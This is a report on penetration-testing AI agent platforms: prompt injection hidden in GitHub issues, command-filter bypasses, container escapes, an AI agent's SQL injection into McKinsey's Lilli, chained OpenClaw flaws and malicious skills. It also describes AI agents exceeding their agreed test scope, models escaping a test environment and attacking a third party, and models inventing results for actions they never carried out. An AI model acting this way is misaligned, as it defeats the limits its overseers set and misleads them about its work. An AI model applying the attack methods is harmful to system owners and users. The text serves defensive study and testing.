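Suppose the bookshop hires testers to examine its order agent. The bookshop and the testers first agree on a written scope, which lists the systems the testers may attack, the actions they must avoid and the people who can stop the test. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules for a test of a university's network. Testers were not allowed to use phishing, lock people out of their accounts, or do anything that could interrupt a service or destroy data. Any system not on the list, including those of outside suppliers, was off limits.

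The scope of a test needs particular care on an agent platform, because the agent's tools may reach an email provider, a payment company and real customers. The bookshop's testers should work on a copy of the platform with invented customers, and compare its settings with the live ones, since a flaw may exist in only one.

The testers then decide which threat actors to imitate. A threat actor is a type of attacker with a particular starting position. For the bookshop, these might include a customer with an account, an employee who can give the agent tasks, and a stranger who has written a skill that the agent uses. A flaw that any customer can exploit is usually more urgent than one that requires an employee's login.

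To find promising attack routes, the testers list every tool the agent can call, the credential each tool uses and what that credential gives access to. They also list every place where outsiders' text reaches the agent. In the bookshop, these lists would show a possible route from the courier's note, which any customer can write, to the email tool, which can send to any address.

The testers next attempt prompt injection. They plant instructions to do something harmless but easy to detect, such as emailing an address they control, and repeat each attempt because the same text may work only sometimes. Baek and colleagues recommend recording whether each attack only changes what the model writes, changes which action the agent chooses, or has a real effect, such as sending an email outside the shop.

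Testers can examine the sandbox even if every prompt injection fails. They run a harmless program where the agent's code normally runs and check which files, keys and network addresses the program can reach. This shows how much damage a hijacked agent could do.

For each finding, the final report gives the attacker's starting access, the steps, the evidence and the effect, so that the developers can reproduce it. After the repair, the testers retry the same steps and close variations of them. Testers who repeated only the original attack would have missed the SalesBleed flaws, for example.

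### What a test adds to an audit

Penetration testers attack the running system, with its actual settings, keys and network, so they can find mistakes that a code auditor may not be able to see. For example, someone may have used a cloud dashboard to give a container access to the wrong storage area.

Penetration tests can't show that no flaws remain. In the university test, ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, but no one found more than 13. Most of the flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports, so a different tester would probably have produced a very different list.

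Failed injections are also weak evidence of safety. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, and this limit applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. A new model, tool or permission can make the results outdated.

### A bug report that took over its reader

Researchers have mostly studied open-source agents, because anyone can examine them. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues describe two tests their IBM Research team ran on proprietary products in 2025.

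One product was an assistant for fixing bugs. When a developer tagged an issue (a bug report on a project's GitHub page), the assistant copied the project and gave one or more agents the issue's text and comments. The agents suggested where the bug was and how to fix it, and a judging step chose an answer to post as a comment. With another tag, agents also wrote the fix, which a developer could review and accept.

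The testers considered two threat actors. A contributor could read the project's code and open issues but couldn't change the code. An owner could change the code and apply the tags. The contributor matters more because almost anyone could be one on a public project.

People write GitHub issues in Markdown, a formatting language that GitHub turns into a web page. The testers hid instructions in a link with no visible text, so the page showed only blank space. The assistant read the original Markdown, so the instructions entered its context window. A developer could read the whole page, see an ordinary bug report and start the attack by tagging the assistant.

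The assistant also relied too heavily on bug reports. It compared the error messages in an issue with the code, but when they didn't match, it often treated the issue as correct. An attacker could invent an error and tell the assistant to alter its own copy of the project to match. The real project didn't change, but the assistant based its suggested fix on the altered copy, so a developer who accepted the fix could introduce a new flaw. Attackers could practise on their own projects, since the assistant was publicly available and gave detailed feedback even when an attack failed.

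The most serious finding involved the assistant's terminal tool, which ran shell commands. Its developers had restricted it to an allowlist of commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, and had blocked some dangerous options. But two of the permitted commands, normally used to edit text and search for files, have little-known features that can start other programs. The developers had blocked one such feature but missed a close variant. A contributor could therefore execute code remotely by opening an issue and waiting for an owner to tag it.

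The agent's code ran in a container, an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. The testers connected from inside the container to their own server and took control of the container. They found that it could also reach cloud storage holding copies of other projects that used the assistant. A stranger's bug report on one project could therefore expose another project's private code.

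The testers had the source code and a diagram of the infrastructure, which saved them time. They believe a determined outsider could have learned much the same by watching how the assistant behaved.

### An agent builder that ran its users' code

The other product let users of an AI service build chatbot agents and publish them at a public web address. It included a tool for running Python programs and let users write their own tools. Because the product was meant to run users' code, the testers checked whether that code could reach anything beyond the user's own agent.

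The testers asked the model for a program that would give them remote control of the container. The model identified the program as possibly unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let users run their own tools directly with any input, so the testers did not need the model, and better safety training for it would not have closed this route.

The container could contact any server on the internet and had access to sensitive resources on its host machine. It also contained security certificates and the addresses of internal services, which could help an attacker extend the attack. Its storage kept files after a session ended, so one user might find another user's files. As with Google's shared environment for Dialogflow chatbots, customers were at risk from a fault that only the platform's operator could fix.

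### Why the developers' defences failed

After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the development teams what protections they had relied on. The bug-fixing assistant's team said that users who tagged an issue were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But users can't meaningfully consent to instructions that the page doesn't show them. Even when all the text is visible, a user who tags an issue is asking for help with a bug and can't judge the agent's commands, because the agent hasn't chosen them yet.

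The team also used pattern matching to check each command against lists of permitted and forbidden text. A command can do more than its name suggests, as the editing and search commands showed. The tool skipped the forbidden list whenever a command matched the permitted list, so an attacker could run a forbidden command by attaching it to a permitted one. A longer forbidden list would have blocked the known tricks but probably missed others. The developers might have been able to remove the general-purpose terminal instead, because the assistant already had separate functions for reading files.

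Finally, the monitoring system didn't flag the attack because it came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. The team had relied on the company's existing cloud security, which had worked for ordinary applications. The agents' steps were also sometimes missing from the logs, which would have made a real attack harder to investigate.

The agent builder's developers assumed users would add safeguards before using their agents in production. Users couldn't add safeguards to the container because the platform controlled it.

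Two tests can't show how common these faults are. Newer models might refuse more of the hidden instructions, but they wouldn't improve container isolation.

The team reviewed OpenClaw's code in February 2026 to see whether practice had improved. They found many of the protections that the two products lacked, including containers for tools and allowlists for people who message the agent. But the owner's main session ran outside the sandbox by default, and the agent could modify its own program and settings. OpenClaw also had permission rules at several levels with a complicated order of priority, so an owner could easily write a rule that didn't work as intended.

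### Comparing models and frameworks

Many developers build agents with a framework, which is ready-made software that connects models to tools and passes work between agents. In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) tested whether the choice of framework affects security. They built the same simulated university office, with seven specialised agents, in two frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI. They ran each version with five models and tried 13 attacks on every combination, for 130 cases.

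This table shows how many attacks each combination refused, counted from the study's full list of outcomes.

| Model | AutoGen, out of 13 | CrewAI, out of 13 | Both, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 8 | 4 | 12 (46.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 5 | 11 (42.3%) |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5 | 11 (42.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 10 (38.5%) |
| Grok 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 (38.5%) |

The agents refused 52.3% of attacks in AutoGen and 30.8% in CrewAI. Each case ran only once, and the best and worst models differed by two refusals, so the results aren't enough to rank the models. The gap between frameworks is larger, at 14 refusals, but Grok 2 accounts for six of them. Without Grok 2, the rates would be 50% and 35%.

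Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen does better because its agents must explicitly decide to hand over a task, and because each new agent sees the whole conversation. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary these features separately.

The refusal rates are also a poor measure of actual harm, because an attack counted as successful if the agent attempted it, even if something else stopped it. For example, Grok 2 in CrewAI ran code to fetch credentials from Google's cloud, but the code failed because the test system wasn't hosted there. Some models invented results for actions they hadn't carried out, which made those cases hard to classify.

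Seven of the 13 attacks only tried to make the agents describe themselves, their instructions or their tools. Another was a legitimate request for student data, meant as a baseline, but five of the ten combinations turned it down, which was scored as a refusal. Only one attack hid its instructions in web content, so the results mostly concern malicious requests that a user types directly.

*Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur et al., 2026) describes a larger, automated test by researchers at the security company Enkrypt AI. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and "black-box" means the attackers can't see inside it. The researchers generated 120 scenarios for each of seven kinds of risk and tried them on a restaurant receptionist built in CrewAI and a group of stock-advice agents built in AutoGen, running each system with four models.

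One study reports a privacy risk of 65% for the multi-agent system and concludes that design matters more than the choice of model. But the receptionist and the stock advisers had different jobs and tools as well as different frameworks, so the test can't show which difference mattered. The percentages are average scores on a checklist, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Neither study is a good basis for choosing a framework.

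### The McKinsey case

In February 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent belonged to CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing and describes the break-in in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*.

The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of the platform's web addresses, 22 of which didn't require a login. One of these saved users' searches in the database. Its developers had used a parameterised query for the text of each search, but they copied the field names from the visitor's request straight into the command. Simplified, the command had this form:

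```sql
INSERT INTO searches (field_name_from_request) VALUES (?)
```

The question mark protects the search text but not the field name, so a visitor can change what the command does by supplying a specially written field name. Developers can prevent this SQL injection by accepting only field names on a fixed list.

The agent found that the database's error messages repeated the field names it had sent. Over 15 rounds, it used those messages to work out the command's structure, until the database returned real data. CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access within two hours. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told the news site The Stack that the attack cost $20 in model usage.

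CodeWall reported that it could reach a large amount of data, including 46.5 million chat messages. McKinsey responded on 11 March in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), saying that it fixed the flaw within hours. It added that an investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized person had accessed client data.

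A person close to McKinsey also disputed CodeWall's description of the files. According to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, this person said the files were in separate storage and "never at risk", although the agent had obtained a list of their names.

| Material | Accessible, according to CodeWall | Evidence that someone read or took it |
|---|---|---|
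| Chat messages | 46.5 million | The agent retrieved some live data, but CodeWall doesn't say how many messages it read |
| Files | 728,000 | The agent listed file names; McKinsey's side denies that the files were exposed |
| User accounts | 57,000 | The agent saw at least one real employee identifier |
| Instructions for Lilli's models | 95 configurations | CodeWall says an attacker could have changed them, not that its agent did |

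The two companies' accounts can both be true, because CodeWall describes what data the flaw made accessible and McKinsey describes what investigators found. McKinsey's statement covers only client information, so it doesn't rule out that the agent read other messages. The reliability of the "no evidence" finding also depends on how complete the logs were, which McKinsey doesn't address in the statement.

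CodeWall's evidence is incomplete too. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of its counts. The agent could have inferred these totals from the database without retrieving the records.

Write access was probably the greatest danger. Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions for its models, were in the same database. An attacker who changed them wouldn't need prompt injection, because the models are supposed to follow these instructions. Lilli could then have given consultants bad advice or put confidential information in its answers. CodeWall claims that such a change would leave no trace in the logs, but according to the commentary, this depends on how the database records changes.

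Whether this was a penetration test is debatable, because penetration tests require authorization. McKinsey has a public disclosure policy for outsiders who look for and report flaws, and Price told The Stack that he considers it explicit permission to test. According to the commentary, a disclosure policy isn't blanket permission to explore a live database, and nobody had confirmed that this one covered Lilli. CodeWall's agent had suggested McKinsey as a target.

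Price also said that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because many scanners test the values that visitors submit and ignore the field names. A widely used free scanner that CodeWall tried missed the flaw too.

### How AI testers compare with people

CodeWall chose which success to publish, so that result can't show how AI testers usually perform. Lin and colleagues, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan, ran a fairer comparison in which ten professionals and several AI systems tested the same university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of each attempt and scored each valid flaw by its severity and technical difficulty. The network wasn't an agent platform, but testing an agent platform requires many of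 the same skills.

The researchers' system, ARTEMIS, uses one AI agent to direct others that investigate several targets at once. A version that combined models from several companies came second overall. It submitted 11 findings, nine of which were valid, and cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. A version running on GPT-5 cost $18 an hour and came seventh, with six valid findings out of 11. The study's summary mentions both the second place and the $18 price, but these results belong to different versions.

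ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a web page, but ARTEMIS missed it. It also mistook redirects to a login page for successful logins. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers could not open its page.

When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had overlooked, it found each at least once. It seems to have had more trouble recognising what was worth investigating than carrying out the attacks.

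The test was easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and allowed activity they would normally have blocked. Most penetration tests also last one to two weeks, which gives people more time to follow up on what they find.

AI testers have become more capable since then. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Amazon began selling an autonomous penetration-testing service in March 2026.

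### Human testers with AI help

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a controlled study of people who use AI for penetration testing. The researchers paired 40 testers by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network. The researchers also ran the AI alone once.

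| Measure | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 26.8 | 66.0 | 76 |
| Found a flaw in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested something out of scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The AI working alone found more flaws than the average person with AI help, but it never got beyond the outer part of the network. It kept working on one weak application, while some of the people noticed their AI was stuck and directed it elsewhere. The number of flaws found can therefore mislead readers about how far an attacker could get.

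A person working without AI got the highest individual score. People without AI also found 16 flaws that nobody with AI found, 11 of them high or critical in severity. Of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same application. A company that always uses the same AI tool may keep missing the same flaws, so it makes sense to vary the tools and include some human-led testing.

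AI also made more work for the experts who checked the reports. They had to judge 411 possible findings from testers with AI and 139 from testers without it. They rejected 25.5% of the first group and about 19% of the second, so most of the extra work came from the larger number of reports.

The out-of-scope testing is worrying because every tester had given the AI clear limits. In one case, the AI suggested attacking a network outside the scope, and the tester selected that option. The AI treated this as permission and continued even after recognising that the original scope didn't include the network. Four testers accounted for 87% of the out-of-scope actions, but most of the others who used AI also had at least one.

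Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope with network controls, because neither instructions nor human supervision was enough. These controls need testing too. *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* (Bloch, 2026) describes an OpenAI security test in which two models escaped their test environment through an unknown flaw and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

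The study used only one network and one inexpensive AI set-up, so these effects may be larger or smaller in other tests. A stronger model might get further on its own, but it wouldn't necessarily be better at staying within scope.

### Gaps in the published tests

In September 2026, Baek and colleagues examined 22 red-teaming studies of AI agents that had released code, attack texts, data or other materials. Most of the work covered prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety training), poisoned memory and attacks through tools. Sixteen of the studies tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Only seven of the 22 tested a defence.

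Fewer of the studies covered attacks that persist across sessions, failures of human oversight, or faults in systems that several agents share. IBM's testers found problems in all three areas. For example, files remained after a session, hidden text made approval meaningless, and a container could reach other projects' code. These areas may therefore deserve more attention.

Baek and colleagues stress that the gaps apply only to the 22 studies they selected, so other studies may have covered them. Their requirement for public materials probably excludes many tests of proprietary products, whose owners have good reasons not to release working attacks.

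Results for one group of agents may not apply to another. In one study, agents that passed messages along a chain were particularly vulnerable to an attacker who altered the messages. In another, chains leaked less private information than most other arrangements. The attackers had different powers and goals, so the results don't conflict, but they don't show which arrangement is safest in general. An owner who runs several agents needs a test of that particular arrangement, including a check in a later session of whether planted text still affects what the agents do.

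## What do vulnerability records and skill marketplaces show?

Vulnerability records accumulate for as long as people report flaws, whereas a penetration test covers a few products for a few weeks. OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, has hundreds of published advisories, enough to show which mistakes its developers made repeatedly. The advisories show much less about prompt injection, because people rarely file a bug when a model follows planted instructions. They also leave out most of the risk from skills, which owners install from strangers.

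### How OpenClaw is put together

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project. By 26 August 2026 about 388,000 people had starred it on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

Messages reach OpenClaw through channels such as Telegram, Slack and Discord. Each channel has an adapter, a piece of code that checks the sender against the owner's allowlist. The gateway receives messages from the adapters and passes requests between the other parts. The agent runtime calls the model. When the model generates a command to run, the gateway sends it to a local execution program on the owner's computer, which runs it either in a container or directly, with access to all the owner's files.

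### Where the flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University took 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 and sorted them by the part of OpenClaw they affected. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by mid-February. Another 150 came by the end of February, while the developers were still fixing the first group.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
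| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy, which decides what may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch, which carries out tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven critical and 47 high-severity advisories. This is a particular concern because the gateway passes requests to every other part.

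The advisory counts depend partly on how OpenClaw is built and where researchers looked. For example, OpenClaw's 15 channel adapters were written separately, so one misunderstanding could lead to many advisories.

### Names that anyone can take

Most messaging services give each account a permanent identifier and let users choose a display name or username. Several OpenClaw adapters accepted either one when they checked the allowlist. Simplified, the check and its repair looked like this:

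```js
allowed = list.includes(sender.id) || list.includes(sender.name)  // before
allowed = list.includes(sender.id)                                // after
```

Suppose the bookshop's owner allows "ana" to give the agent instructions. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, anyone could change their display name to "ana" and pass the check. Telegram usernames are unique, but people can give them up, and whoever claims Ana's old username would inherit her access.

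This mistake caused 13 of the first 190 advisories and affected services including Discord, Google Chat and iMessage. Another ten advisories described adapters that didn't properly verify that incoming messages came from the messaging service.

Ordinary testing didn't catch the problem because the developers had intended the allowlist to accept usernames. One automated test confirmed that a Telegram message from an allowed username got through. After the fix, the developers reversed the test's expected result. They also wrote a tool that replaced usernames in owners' allowlists with permanent identifiers, since the stricter check would otherwise have locked out legitimate users.

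Suwansathit and colleagues recommend one shared identity check for all adapters. Developers would then have to get the check right only once, but a mistake in it would affect every channel.

### Commands judged by their text

OpenClaw's command policy compared the text of a command with a list of what the owner had approved. The shell, the program that runs the command, could interpret the same text differently. Between 22 and 24 February, the developers fixed three flaws of this kind.

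In one vulnerability, OpenClaw's policy blocked a dangerous option by its full name, but the program also accepted a shortened form that wasn't on the blocklist. Another involved a program that contains many smaller tools, including a shell. If the owner approved one use of that shell, OpenClaw saved the program's name, and later commands could use the shell to run anything. In the third, the policy and the shell interpreted line breaks differently, so an attacker could hide a second command inside a harmless one.

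Each fix made the policy parse commands more like the shell does, but shells have many other unusual rules. Eykholt and colleagues bypassed a similar text filter in one of the proprietary products they tested. A safer design is to start an approved program directly and pass its arguments separately, so that no shell interprets the text. This resembles a parameterised query, but it also prevents the agent from using the shell to combine programs, which many coding tasks rely on. The approved program can still have dangerous options, so the policy has to check those too.

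### How moderate flaws combine

Three of the advisories, none rated critical, together let an attacker go from a single tool call to full control of the owner's computer.

OpenClaw let an agent's tool call specify any gateway address. A hijacked agent could therefore connect to the attacker's server, and it would send the owner's gateway token when it connected. The attacker could use the token to log in to the real gateway as an operator. Operators could change the list of approved commands with a request, so the attacker could add any program to the list and then run it.

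No part checked the whole sequence, and each relied on an assumption that would be reasonable if everyone involved were trustworthy. The tool treated the address it was given as safe, and the gateway treated anyone allowed to run commands as fit to change the rules for running them.

The developers limited the addresses and removed the request that changed the approval list. Those patches block this route, but there may be other ways to complete either step. An earlier flaw, CVE-2026-25253, had exposed the same token through OpenClaw's browser interface. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that this interface accepted a gateway address from a link and automatically sent the token there. Restricting the gateway to connections from the owner's computer didn't help, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection. The developers fixed that flaw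 in version 2026.1.29 in late January, but the agent's tools still accepted unsafe addresses until a separate fix in February.

In the later part of the attack, a hijacked agent had another way to change the rules for running commands. It could exploit the outdated list of protected settings described in an OpenClaw advisory in the OSV database.

If two parts of a system each have several flaws, an attacker may be able to pair any flaw in one with any flaw in the other. Patching one flaw removes only the combinations that include it. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore propose that every request, whichever route it takes, pass through a single checkpoint that examines who started it, which command it will run and with what parameters. Adding the checkpoint would be a large change to a program whose parts each make their own checks, and every future feature would have to use it.

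### Why so few advisories involve prompt injection

Only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) concern the context window, where prompt injection takes effect. This percentage does not measure how much of OpenClaw's risk comes from injection.

Some of these advisories describe how OpenClaw added outsiders' text, such as Slack channel descriptions, log headers and file paths, to the context window without treating it as untrusted. A related advisory describes how OpenClaw stored messages from one agent to another as though the user had typed them, so an attacker who influenced one agent could give instructions to another. The developers added a label that records where each message came from. Such flaws fit the advisory system well because someone can identify the faulty code and repair it.

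A model's tendency to obey planted text can't be fixed by correcting a line of code, and it depends on which model the owner chooses. Shan and colleagues tried 47 hostile scenarios on OpenClaw with six models, and the share of attacks it resisted ranged from 17% to 83%. Some scenarios used direct requests instead of planted text, so these aren't injection rates, but they show how much OpenClaw's security can change without any change to its code. When they added a layer that checked tool calls and asked a person to approve risky ones, the best result rose to 92%, but the worst was still 19%.

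Advisories that do involve injection may also appear under another heading. Snyk, a security company with its own vulnerability database, lists a flaw that lets an attacker use "a prompt-injected model" to change protected settings. It appears to be the same flaw as the one in OSV, and Snyk files it under access control. That label makes sense for the developer, who has to repair a missing check, but anyone who counts advisories by label will miss the injection that starts the attack.

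The 2.3% therefore reflects where developers found code to fix. The familiar access-control and parsing errors that make up the rest of the records also matter for injection, because they determine what a hijacked agent can do.

### The records since April

Steinberger's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* gives the project's own figures up to 30 April. OpenClaw had received 1,309 reports since 10 January, of which it had published 535 and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. It had closed an even larger share of the reports marked critical as invalid (95 of 109, or 87%). The 470 advisories in the Texas A&M study were probably published ones, so they would not include reports closed as invalid.

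Many of the rejected reports described intended behaviour, such as an agent running commands it had permission to run. OpenClaw is meant for a single trusted user, so its developers also don't count it as a flaw if people who share an agent can all use its tools. But the developers have an interest in rejecting embarrassing reports, and outsiders can't check the ones that stay private.

Radical Notion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, an undated page on a vulnerability-tracking site, counts 401 OpenClaw flaws with CVE identifiers. Their average severity score is 7.0 out of 10. Eleven have a publicly known exploit, but none is in the catalogue of flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knows attackers have used. Their absence from that catalogue is only weak evidence that OpenClaw users are safe, because an attacker with a malicious skill or a planted email doesn't need a listed flaw,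 and some incidents never receive an identifier.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) describes another familiar mistake, a missing authorization check in OpenClaw's Slack channel. The vulnerability was published in late September and rated high severity.

An audit of OpenClaw by Trail of Bits, under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, gives a more systematic picture. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the auditors, working with AI, confirmed 24 flaws: two high severity, 16 medium and six low. None was critical, which is encouraging because the project had published 14 critical advisories by the end of April. However, one audit isn't directly comparable with months of reports from many people.

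The causes were similar to those in the Texas A&M study. Permissions got lost when a request passed through several steps, different parts used different names for the same thing, and OpenClaw sometimes checked one resource and then acted on another. Long-running agents could also keep access after the owner had withdrawn it. The developers fixed all the flaws that needed action, but the pattern suggests that scattered checks were still a problem after months of individual patches.

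### OpenClaw's newer defences

Besides patching, the project has moved features out of the core program into plugins, so an installation can contain less code to attack. Prompts and logs can now contain a reference to a credential instead of the credential itself. Automated scanners check the developers' changes, and tests run the agent on every proposed change. OpenClaw's blog also describes an optional approval mode that first checks each command against fixed rules, has a reviewer handle low-risk commands the rules don't cover, and keeps a person involved.

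OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox for untrusted code and a protected store for credentials. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, the sandbox is off by default and the stored credentials aren't encrypted. An owner who chose OpenClaw for its simple installation may never find the sandbox setting. Turning the sandbox on by default would protect more people but break tasks that need the owner's files, and some users would probably switch it off.

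### What a malicious skill can do

OpenClaw loads a skill's instructions into the context window and gives them the same level of trust as the owner's instructions. When Suwansathit and colleagues examined the program, it installed skills without checking a digital signature, so it couldn't detect whether someone had altered them.

A skill named `yahoofinance` on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, was advertised as a tool for retrieving share prices. According to its instructions, users needed an extra program, which Windows users had to download and Mac users had to install by running a command. Both methods led to malware, and the skill had no financial features.

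The agent's role was to pass the instructions on to its owner, who might trust them more coming from the agent than from a stranger's web page. OpenClaw's command policy couldn't stop the attack because the owner, not the agent, ran the program. A scan of the skill's files would have found no malware because the malware was on other websites.

### How many skills are vulnerable?

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest early study of skills, covered two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, but not ClawHub. Neither of the two required a security review. The researchers collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills, those not in English and those whose authors' projects had disappeared.

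One program searched the skills for suspicious patterns in their instructions and scripts, while another looked for signs such as invisible text and embedded passwords. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each skill that either program had picked out and judged whether it was vulnerable. This process flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of the total.

To measure the process's accuracy, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing its results, and judged 63 to be vulnerable. The process flagged 60 skills, including 52 of those 63, which gives a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%. The false alarms and missed skills roughly cancel out, and correcting for both gives an estimate that 26.5% of skills are vulnerable. Allowing for chance and for variation in the model's answers, Liu and colleagues put the true share between 23% and 30%.

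Skills with scripts were flagged more often than skills with only instructions, at 40.6% compared with 24.2%. The paper calls them "2.12× more likely" to be vulnerable, but 2.12 is an odds ratio, and the probability is only about 1.7 times as high. Odds are the share of skills flagged divided by the share not flagged, which is about 0.68 for skills with scripts and 0.32 for those with only instructions.

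The difference also doesn't prove that scripts cause the problem, because skills with scripts may do riskier jobs. Only 11.5% of the skills had scripts, so more than four-fifths of those flagged contained only instructions. An owner who inspects only code would miss most of the flagged skills. Actively maintained skills were flagged about as often as neglected ones.

### Vulnerable is not the same as malicious

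In the study, "vulnerable" covers everything from a careless habit to deliberate theft. This table sorts the skills by the most severe pattern found in each.

| Severity | Examples | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| High | Hidden instructions, disguised code, collecting credentials | 5.2% |
| Medium | Sending data to a fixed outside address, using administrator rights | 8.1% |
| Low | Accepting any version of a package, asking for unnecessary permissions | 12.8% |
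| None found | | 73.9% |

Liu and colleagues manually reviewed the 87 riskiest skills and found clear signs of malice in only 23. This supports a more cautious reading than their description of the high-severity patterns as strongly suggesting malicious intent. The other skills also behaved dangerously, but an honest author could have made the same choices. For example, a backup skill has to copy files to another server, and its author may have configured the wrong one.

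The same difficulty arises with security tools. The process flagged 67.4% of the skills meant for security testing, but such skills are supposed to look for passwords and sensitive files. The researchers reviewed 60 of the flagged skills, and about two-thirds appeared legitimate.

The 23 skills are less than 0.1% of those analysed, but the true share may be higher because nobody reviewed the rest by hand. Malicious skills are also more likely to disappear before researchers can examine them, and 17.3% of the skills originally collected came from projects that no longer existed.

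A few malicious skills can still do a lot of harm if people install them. One cloud-backup skill with 2,847 downloads collected login keys and sent them to an outside server. A code-review skill contained hidden instructions to approve any code with a particular comment and to send parts of the conversation elsewhere. A team that relied on it could have published an attacker's code because its own reviewing agent had approved it.

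Vulnerable and malicious skills need different responses. An honest author can fix a vulnerable skill after a warning, for example by restricting a package version or removing an unnecessary permission. The registry has to remove a malicious skill, and anyone who ran it should replace the credentials it could access.

### What registries check now

Malicious skills were still reaching ClawHub in June, when *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several, including two that stole information from Macs. The report doesn't give the share of skills in the registry that were malicious, so it can't show whether the problem was growing.

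According to OpenClaw's blog, ClawHub now checks each skill with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and uses NVIDIA's SkillSpector to look for hidden instructions and other risks specific to agents. Each skill also has a card describing what it does and where it came from. The Chinese technology company Tencent has since added its own scanner for skills and plugins.

These checks are useful for different attacks. A malware scanner is good at recognising harmful files, but detecting `yahoofinance` required a check that could interpret the skill's instructions and flag its request to download a program as suspicious. However, many legitimate skills make similar requests. An attacker can also replace the file behind a link after the scan, so a clean result doesn't guarantee that the download will stay safe.

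False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose one skill in 1,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches every malicious skill but also flags 5% of honest ones. Among 10,000 skills, it would flag 10 malicious ones and about 500 honest ones. In his post about the figures to the end of April, Steinberger wrote that the team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation cases in a month. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

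Suwansathit and colleagues also recommend digital signatures and labels that mark third-party instructions for the model. A signature can prove that nobody changed a skill after its author signed it, but a malicious author can sign one too. Labels work only if the model gives third-party text less authority, and training has not made that fully reliable. Owners still need to limit what an agent can reach while it uses a skill, as they would with an agent that reads strangers' email.

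### Is OpenClaw typical?

OpenClaw has so many advisories partly because so many researchers examine it, and Steinberger describes each CVE against it as "a career trophy". Comparing its total with a less famous project's is therefore of little use, and checking whether other agent software has the same kinds of fault is more informative.

Judging commands by their text is a common mistake. The security company Adversa AI tested 11 popular open-source agents that write code or operate a computer, and bypassed the command filters in 10 of them. According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), the shell rewrote commands that the filters had classed as harmless. Some agents split commands into parts before checking them, which helped but didn't stop every type of bypass. Only Continue, which evaluates commands in several stages, blocked all the attacks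 tested.

In June, Microsoft described an attack on its AutoGen framework that combined three minor flaws. *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the attack could let a malicious website run programs on the computer of someone whose agent visited it. Microsoft has fixed the flaws. As with OpenClaw's gateway, the severity of each flaw on its own understated what an attacker could do with all three.

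Software that supports an agent can also introduce flaws. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) describes a network setting in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw. The setting let malicious websites reach the model server on the owner's machine. An attacker could change the template that the server uses to prepare the model's input, planting instructions that remained in later conversations. Scanning emails and skills wouldn't find those instructions, because they would be part of the model's set-up.

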